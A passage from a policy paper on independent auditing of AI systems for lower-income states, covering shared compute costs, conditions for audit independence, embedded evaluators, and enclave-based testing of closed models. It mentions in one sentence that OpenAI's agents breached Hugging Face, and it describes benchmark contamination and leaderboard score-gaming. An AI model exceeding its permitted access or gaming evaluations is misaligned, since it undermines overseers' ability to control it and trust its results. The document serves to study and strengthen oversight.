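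Grigorian's objection is convincing against the last column and fairly convincing against the middle one, unless the region has enough researchers and companies to use the cluster fully. It is much less convincing against the first, because ten countries sharing the testing facility would each pay $57,000 a year. Checking whether a benefits system treats people correctly is also closer to the good governance that Grigorian recommends than to industrial policy.

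There is also a case for subsidising this work. Nagar and Eaves argue that governments have to support people who create public goods, which anyone can use without leaving less for others, because those people cannot collect much of the benefit as income. A published audit is one example. If Togo finds that a chatbot gives dangerous advice in French, Benin can use the result without paying, so each country has a reason to wait for the other to do the audit.

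The subsidy could pay for auditors instead of hardware. At 30% utilisation, the testing facility provides about 84,000 useful accelerator-hours a year at $6.74 each. Renting those hours would cost between $230,000 and $297,000 at October's prices, so the ten countries would pay roughly $270,000 to $340,000 a year extra for machines that no cloud company could switch off. That money would employ five or six auditors at the $50,000 salary assumed earlier. A region without auditors should hire them first and rent its computing power. A region that already has auditors and needs to keep certain tests away from commercial providers could buy a single eight-accelerator server for about $320,000 and rent the rest.

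## Access terms that would keep audits independent

Little evidence so far supports Premise 6, that states would use shared compute for oversight. Most public computing programmes mainly serve researchers, and the design of the Global Fund for AI sets no money aside for audits. Even if a region hires auditors and buys a server, start-ups could use all the time on it. Better access rules could make oversight more likely. They also affect whether the audits can be trusted, because a company or ministry that controls the machines can interfere with tests of its own system.

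### Four conditions of independence

An audit is independent if the audited party cannot:

- stop it,
- watch it,
- choose its questions, or
- suppress its findings.

Under these conditions, a company may still explain its system, correct factual mistakes in a draft and publish a reply. It may not see the test questions in advance or delay the report until interest in it has faded. METR's August investigation at OpenAI did not meet the conditions on questions and publication, because OpenAI had a say in both.

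The list omits money because money usually affects independence through the four conditions. For example, an auditor who hopes for another contract may choose gentle questions without being asked to. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that American financial auditing and European aviation certification both have independence rules, and that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries. It adds that many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies they would examine. While experts are scarce, it would accept other safeguards if auditors justify and disclose them. A country with only three people who can test a language model, one of them a former Google engineer, might need such an exception.

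### Terms for a shared facility

The conditions translate into rules that a facility's members could adopt before it opens.

| Term | What the rules would say | What the audited party could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved time | Auditors get a fixed share of accelerator-hours, and others may use only what they leave | Stop the audit |
| Host agreement | The host may not seize machines or data, or disconnect a user, without an order from an agreed tribunal | Stop the audit |
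| Local copies | The facility stores every version of the open-weight models that members' public services use | Stop or watch the audit |
| Confidential tests | Auditors encrypt their questions, and staff may not read or log them | Watch the audit |
| Donor exclusion | Donors see the accounts but not the applications | Stop the audit or choose its questions |
| Publication by default | Reports appear after a fixed period unless an independent reviewer finds a security reason for delay | Suppress the findings |

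Reserving 5% of a 200-accelerator pool that runs 70% of the time would give auditors about 61,000 accelerator-hours a year, enough for about 279 audits of 220 hours each. Publishing how many of those hours auditors claimed would directly test premise 6. If they claimed only 3,000, the region should stop buying accelerators for them and find out what else they lack.

A host agreement can make it a breach of a treaty or contract for a government to send police into a data centre, with compensation for the other members, but it cannot physically prevent this. Auditors should therefore keep encrypted copies of their questions and results in their own countries. The facility could also record a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of each model file so that an auditor can later prove which version failed.

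Keeping test questions secret matters most when they are expensive to replace, such as those written by native speakers of Twi or Amharic. A model trained on the questions can score well without being any safer. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training of roughly half of 31 models, though much of this leakage may be accidental. The paper also cites a leading company that tried 27 private versions of its model on a public leaderboard and published the best score.

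Excluding donors from allocation decisions goes further than limiting their votes, because a cloud company with 20% of a committee's votes could not block an application to test its chatbot but would still read the application.

Publication by default requires a way to detect audits that go unreported. Medicine had a similar problem with drug trials. According to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, registrations at the American trial registry tripled within two years after journal editors made registration a condition of publication in 2005. Among large, publicly funded heart trials, the share reporting positive results fell from 57% before registration became mandatory to 8% afterwards. Other changes in medicine may explain part of that fall, but the fall suggests that researchers had been choosing which results to emphasise. An audit register could work the same way, except that a public entry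 made before testing would warn the company. To avoid this, the facility could seal each entry until the tests end and then open it, whether or not a report follows.

### Legal duties to open a closed model

None of these rules gives an auditor access to a model whose maker keeps the weights private. The EU has the clearest legal power to require such access. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to help, and demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code. It can fine a company that refuses.

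A smaller state could copy that law, but its market would not be as large as Europe's. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) describe AI bills pending in Nigeria and Kenya. The main Nigerian bill includes risk assessments and penalties, but they judge that it lacks the legal and technical detail to govern how companies develop and deploy AI. Critics of the Kenyan bill say it has no effective means of enforcement. Even the laws in the companies' home jurisdictions have gaps. Goyal and colleagues report that the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not trigger mandatory reporting, because California's SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly.

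Purchase contracts are a more realistic way for most lower-income states to get access. A health ministry's contract for a chatbot could let a named auditor test the chatbot with its safeguards on and off. The contract would not cover chatbots that citizens choose for themselves.

### Supervised access on the company's premises

Some companies have begun to let outside evaluators work in their offices. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes giving evaluators access comparable to an employee's, so that they can observe a model during training, follow decisions about its release and talk to staff. It acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what evaluators may see or how they should report. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years.

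In October, Anthropic gave METR similar access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that METR will publish its risk assessments and that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

Working inside the company lets evaluators see more but weakens all four conditions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon agreed. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both companies sought significant control over publication because they feared for their trade secrets. One proposal was to have company staff observe the evaluators at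 work. The companies also choose who evaluates them.

*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) dates the demands for strict control to at least 5 October, and reports that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic says evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but it reviews and signs off reports from new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI says it usually removes secret details and lets evaluators disclose that it made large cuts. A Kenyan or Jamaican institute would be new to both companies, so it would probably start on the stricter terms.

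Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill can still criticise it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* drew on non-public material from Anthropic and found that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. However, a company that shut out METR would attract attention because METR is well known, while few people in San Francisco would notice if a company stopped answering emails from a regulator in Lomé.

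Who should pay for audits is also unsettled. Anthropic pays Accenture for the evaluation, but Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. An international fund could pay evaluators from lower-income countries to join these teams, though the company would still have to give them access.

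### Computing that hides the model and the test

Confidential computing could let an auditor test a closed model without showing the company the questions. The test runs inside an enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. The method that Trask and colleagues describe works as follows:

1. The chip's manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates that let outsiders recognise a genuine chip's signature.
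2. The company or the auditor starts an enclave. The chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory.
3. The chip signs a hash of the software it has loaded. Both sides compare this with the software they agreed to use.
4. The company sends in the weights and the auditor sends in the questions, over encrypted connections. Both approve the code that will run.
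5. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to the recipients chosen in advance, and shuts down.

The company may also want to hide some of the code that runs its model, but hidden code could copy the auditor's questions and send them out. The software therefore restricts hidden code to an approved list of basic operations, none of which can communicate with the outside world. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) stresses that protection has to cover the whole process, from encrypting the questions before they enter to keeping the answers encrypted until they reach the right person.

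In November 2026, Trask and colleagues reported the first such test of a leading company's closed model with another organisation's secret questions. They ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a single H100 in Google's cloud. AVERI, an American institute that researches AI auditing, supplied questions never before given to any model, from the reserve of the AILuminate safety benchmark, and graded the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute separately tested the model with its own questions about harmful content in Singapore. The encryption adds less than 5% to computing time, so a 220-hour audit would take at most 231 hours. Legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than the added computing time.

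The pilot hid the questions less completely than the design is meant to. Google could not replace all its proprietary code in time, so AVERI had to accept some code it could not check. Google's own services also signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip manufacturer do not collude, but here the cloud company was also the company being tested. Half of the paper's 30 authors work at Google, though the paper discloses these weaknesses.

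A regional pool could provide a host with no stake in the audit's result, which the pilot lacked. Only the party that starts an enclave can switch it off, so an auditor using the pool's machines would have that control instead of the company. This may be the best argument for owning hardware when the model is closed. The audit would still require the company's consent, because no code runs until both sides approve it.

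The company might hesitate because researchers with physical access to servers have extracted secret keys from chips of this kind, so it would have to trust the pool's staff and guards. The US government could also forbid it to send model weights abroad. Trask and colleagues have not yet extended the method to the largest models, which need many linked machines.

An enclave also cannot show that the model and filters inside it are the same ones the public uses. An auditor could put 200 of the 5,000 questions to the public service and compare the answers, but the company would then see those 200. No lower-income state can currently compel a company to take part in such a test, though any state could ask for one in a purchase contract.

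### Three cases

The table shows how the four conditions apply to three situations that shared or donated computing is likely to produce, assuming the donor's model is closed and the states have signed no special terms.

| The audited party cannot: | A state tests a donor's model on the donor's cloud | A regional pool tests a member government's welfare system | A pool has ample hardware but no frontier weights |
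|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the audit | Fails | Fails if the government can withhold records | Fails, because the company can close the API account |
| Watch it | Fails | Fails if the government's staff run the machines | Fails, because the company receives every question |
| Choose its questions | Partly met, since terms of use may ban some tests | Fails if the ministry writes the auditor's instructions | Partly met, for the same reason |
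| Suppress its findings | Depends on the donation agreement | Fails if the ministry owns the report | Usually met |

Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe a $200 million partnership, announced in May 2026, through which Anthropic and the Gates Foundation will provide grants, credits for using Anthropic's models and technical support for health, education and economic mobility in poorer countries. They welcome its ambition but worry that many public services will depend on one commercial model and that its quality will be measured by the vendor's own benchmarks. The donors could help at little cost by paying an outside auditor and giving up any right to approve the report. Running the audit in a neutral enclave would also hide the auditor's questions from the vendor.

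In the second case, the audited party is a government, and extra accelerators hardly help because a laptop can analyse most welfare records, as the unpublished child-welfare audit showed. The pool's members would need to exclude the government concerned from decisions about the audit and appoint auditors from another country. If privacy law kept the records in the country, those auditors would have to travel there. The government would also have to agree to publication before anyone knew the findings, ideally as a condition of joining the pool, since it would be much less willing afterwards.

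Rich countries also have trouble keeping government evaluators independent. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at CAISSI, the American government's centre for AI safety, are reporting informally to a White House office, although the centre is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. A foreign regulator that relies on the centre's results would want to know who had seen those results before they were released.

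The pool in the third case could meet all four conditions for any open-weight model, but its hardware would help little with auditing the frontier model. The pool could store that model's answers, run the model that grades them and offer to host an enclave. Beyond that, hiring a lawyer to negotiate access would probably help more than adding another hundred accelerators.

### Compute in return for safety commitments

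Donors may want something back for the computing they share. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) examines making access to AI's benefits conditional on safety commitments. The paper starts from a collective action problem, in which every country may be safer if all of them follow common standards, but each may gain by ignoring them, for example by attracting developers who want to avoid the rules elsewhere. Shared computing, models or money could make following the standards worth more to a country than ignoring them. The paper compares this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology while trying to limit the spread of weapons.

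Sharing might also discourage risky races, because a country that trusts the leaders to share what they build has less reason to rush out a rival system. But Dennis and colleagues note that sharing the technology itself could encourage racing by bringing a lagging country close enough to the leaders to think it could win.

The objection is that poorer states would be trading their consent for access. Dennis and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. A powerful state could restrict a technology that would otherwise spread through ordinary trade, then offer to relax the restriction in return for concessions. Or it could share generously at first, wait until hospitals and ministries depend on the service, and then threaten to withdraw it. Even sincere safety rules can entrench a hierarchy, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did between states with nuclear weapons and those without.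 The states that would have to comply have also had little part in writing the rules. Dennis and colleagues cite a UN finding that 118 countries had joined none of a sample of major AI governance initiatives outside the UN.

A condition on access is easier to defend if it concerns how the shared machines are used and also binds the donor, as a ban on using them to build biological weapons would. A requirement that recipients buy the donor's cloud services or support its position at the UN is harder to defend because it does neither. Recipients should also have votes in the body that decides whether someone has broken a condition.

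A donor can withdraw cloud time more easily than installed chips, so conditions on access are easiest to enforce when the recipient is most dependent on the donor. An arrangement that made these conditions fully enforceable would also let the donor stop an audit.

Audits need so little computing power that each of the ten countries sharing the testing facility described earlier would pay only $57,000 a year. A government is unlikely to rewrite its AI policy for that sum, so a donor would gain almost nothing by asking for broad safety commitments in return. Such bargains make more sense when a country wants thousands of accelerators to build models. Donors could offer computing time for audits without political conditions, subject only to rules against misuse.

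### Misuse of shared machines

Unconditional access can also be dangerous. Dennis and colleagues warn that wider access to advanced AI could help governments run intrusive surveillance and help governments or private groups develop weapons. Poorer countries might suffer most because they have fewer resources to respond.

Limits on computing use would catch some of this but not surveillance. Suppose recognising a face takes 25 billion operations, which is about right for a large model. An H100 working at a tenth of its rated 16-bit speed could process 4,000 faces a second, or roughly 350 million a day. A security ministry with one of a pool's 200 accelerators could therefore watch a large city while using less computing than many research projects.

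Dennis and colleagues suggest audits, reporting requirements and software that classifies users' computing jobs. Such software could probably detect the training of a large model from the number of chips and the traffic between them, but it could not easily distinguish a surveillance system from an audit of one. Checking who the users are would help more. In *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management*, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, proposes to the G7 that owners of large clusters verify users' identities, as banks do, and report who uses the clusters and for what. The proposal is aimed at dangerous model training, but a small facility could apply the same checks to all its users.

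The checks conflict with the rule that nobody may watch an audit. If a register showed that Ghana's health regulator was testing a particular chatbot this week, the supplier could prepare. The facility could instead give the details to a small review panel, with no members from the host government or the donors, and publish them after the audit. The panel would need to see each user's identity and stated purpose, but not the test questions. It could inspect stored programs if it suspected misuse, though it could still miss a ministry that lied about its purpose. A rule barring police and intelligence agencies from the machines would be cruder but easier to enforce.

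### What evaluation networks share

A small regulator might avoid much of this work by using other countries' results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes links government bodies that test advanced models. Galdon Clavell and Magaard count eleven members, of which only Kenya and Singapore are in the Global South, and Singapore is rich. The institutes' budgets average about $10 million, and they mostly study frontier risks, such as biological weapons and loss of control.

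The network does share methods. In a joint exercise led by Singapore, members including Kenya tested two open-weight models in ten languages, among them Kiswahili and Telugu, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. A Tanzanian regulator could use tests like these, since Tanzanians also speak Kiswahili. But choosing open models avoided the problem of closed weights, and membership in the network gives Kenya no right to examine a model that a company has opened to the British or American institute.

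The UN-supported network of AI capacity-building centres has more lower-income members but does different work. dig.watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that countries including Ethiopia, Guinea, Rwanda and Senegal had nominated centres by February. Each centre lists the services it can provide to the others on an "offer sheet". The main example at the session was a 26-hour Saudi course that 6,000 women from 86 countries had completed in a year. The course leads to a Microsoft certificate and is a useful introduction to AI, but it does not train someone who may have to audit Microsoft. The offer sheets could easily include audit services, such as graders who speak Wolof, or a few hundred accelerator-hours.

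The United Nations Panel calls the institutions needed to assess AI independently "embryonic". The networks so far offer lower-income countries shared training and some shared tests, but little help with access.

### Requiring audits as a condition of funding

Reserved computing time and secret test sets help only if someone commissions an audit. Galdon Clavell and Magaard want funders to require an independent evaluation in every grant, loan or purchase contract for an AI system, with more scrutiny for systems that have more power over people. The system's own budget would cover the evaluation, and the contract would guarantee in advance that the results are published. They also want funders to examine effects on people as well as the model, and to pay for tests that work with any supplier's model.

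This is itself a form of conditional access, and a borrowing government could object that a foreign bank was dictating its policy. The objection is weaker than it would be against a demand for geopolitical support, because the condition concerns the funded system and protects the borrower's own citizens. It would be even weaker if local auditors did the work and the bank also published evaluations of its own AI systems.

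Development banks already impose comparable conditions. The World Bank's Environmental and Social Framework sets requirements for the projects the bank finances but, according to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, does not mention AI. The Equator Principles, which a group of banks adopted in 2003, require borrowers to assess the environmental and social effects of large projects. They also helped create new professions in the countries concerned. An audit rule could also create a market for box-ticking audits, as New York's hiring law did for the few employers that complied, so funders would have to check the quality of some reports.

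The sums are small. One percent of the estimated $350 million to $600 million spent each year on AI for development would be $3.5 million to $6 million. That would pay for 70 to 120 audits a year at an assumed $50,000 each, compared with fewer than twenty published in the past decade. If each audit needed 220 accelerator-hours, a single server with eight accelerators could run all 120 in less than five months.
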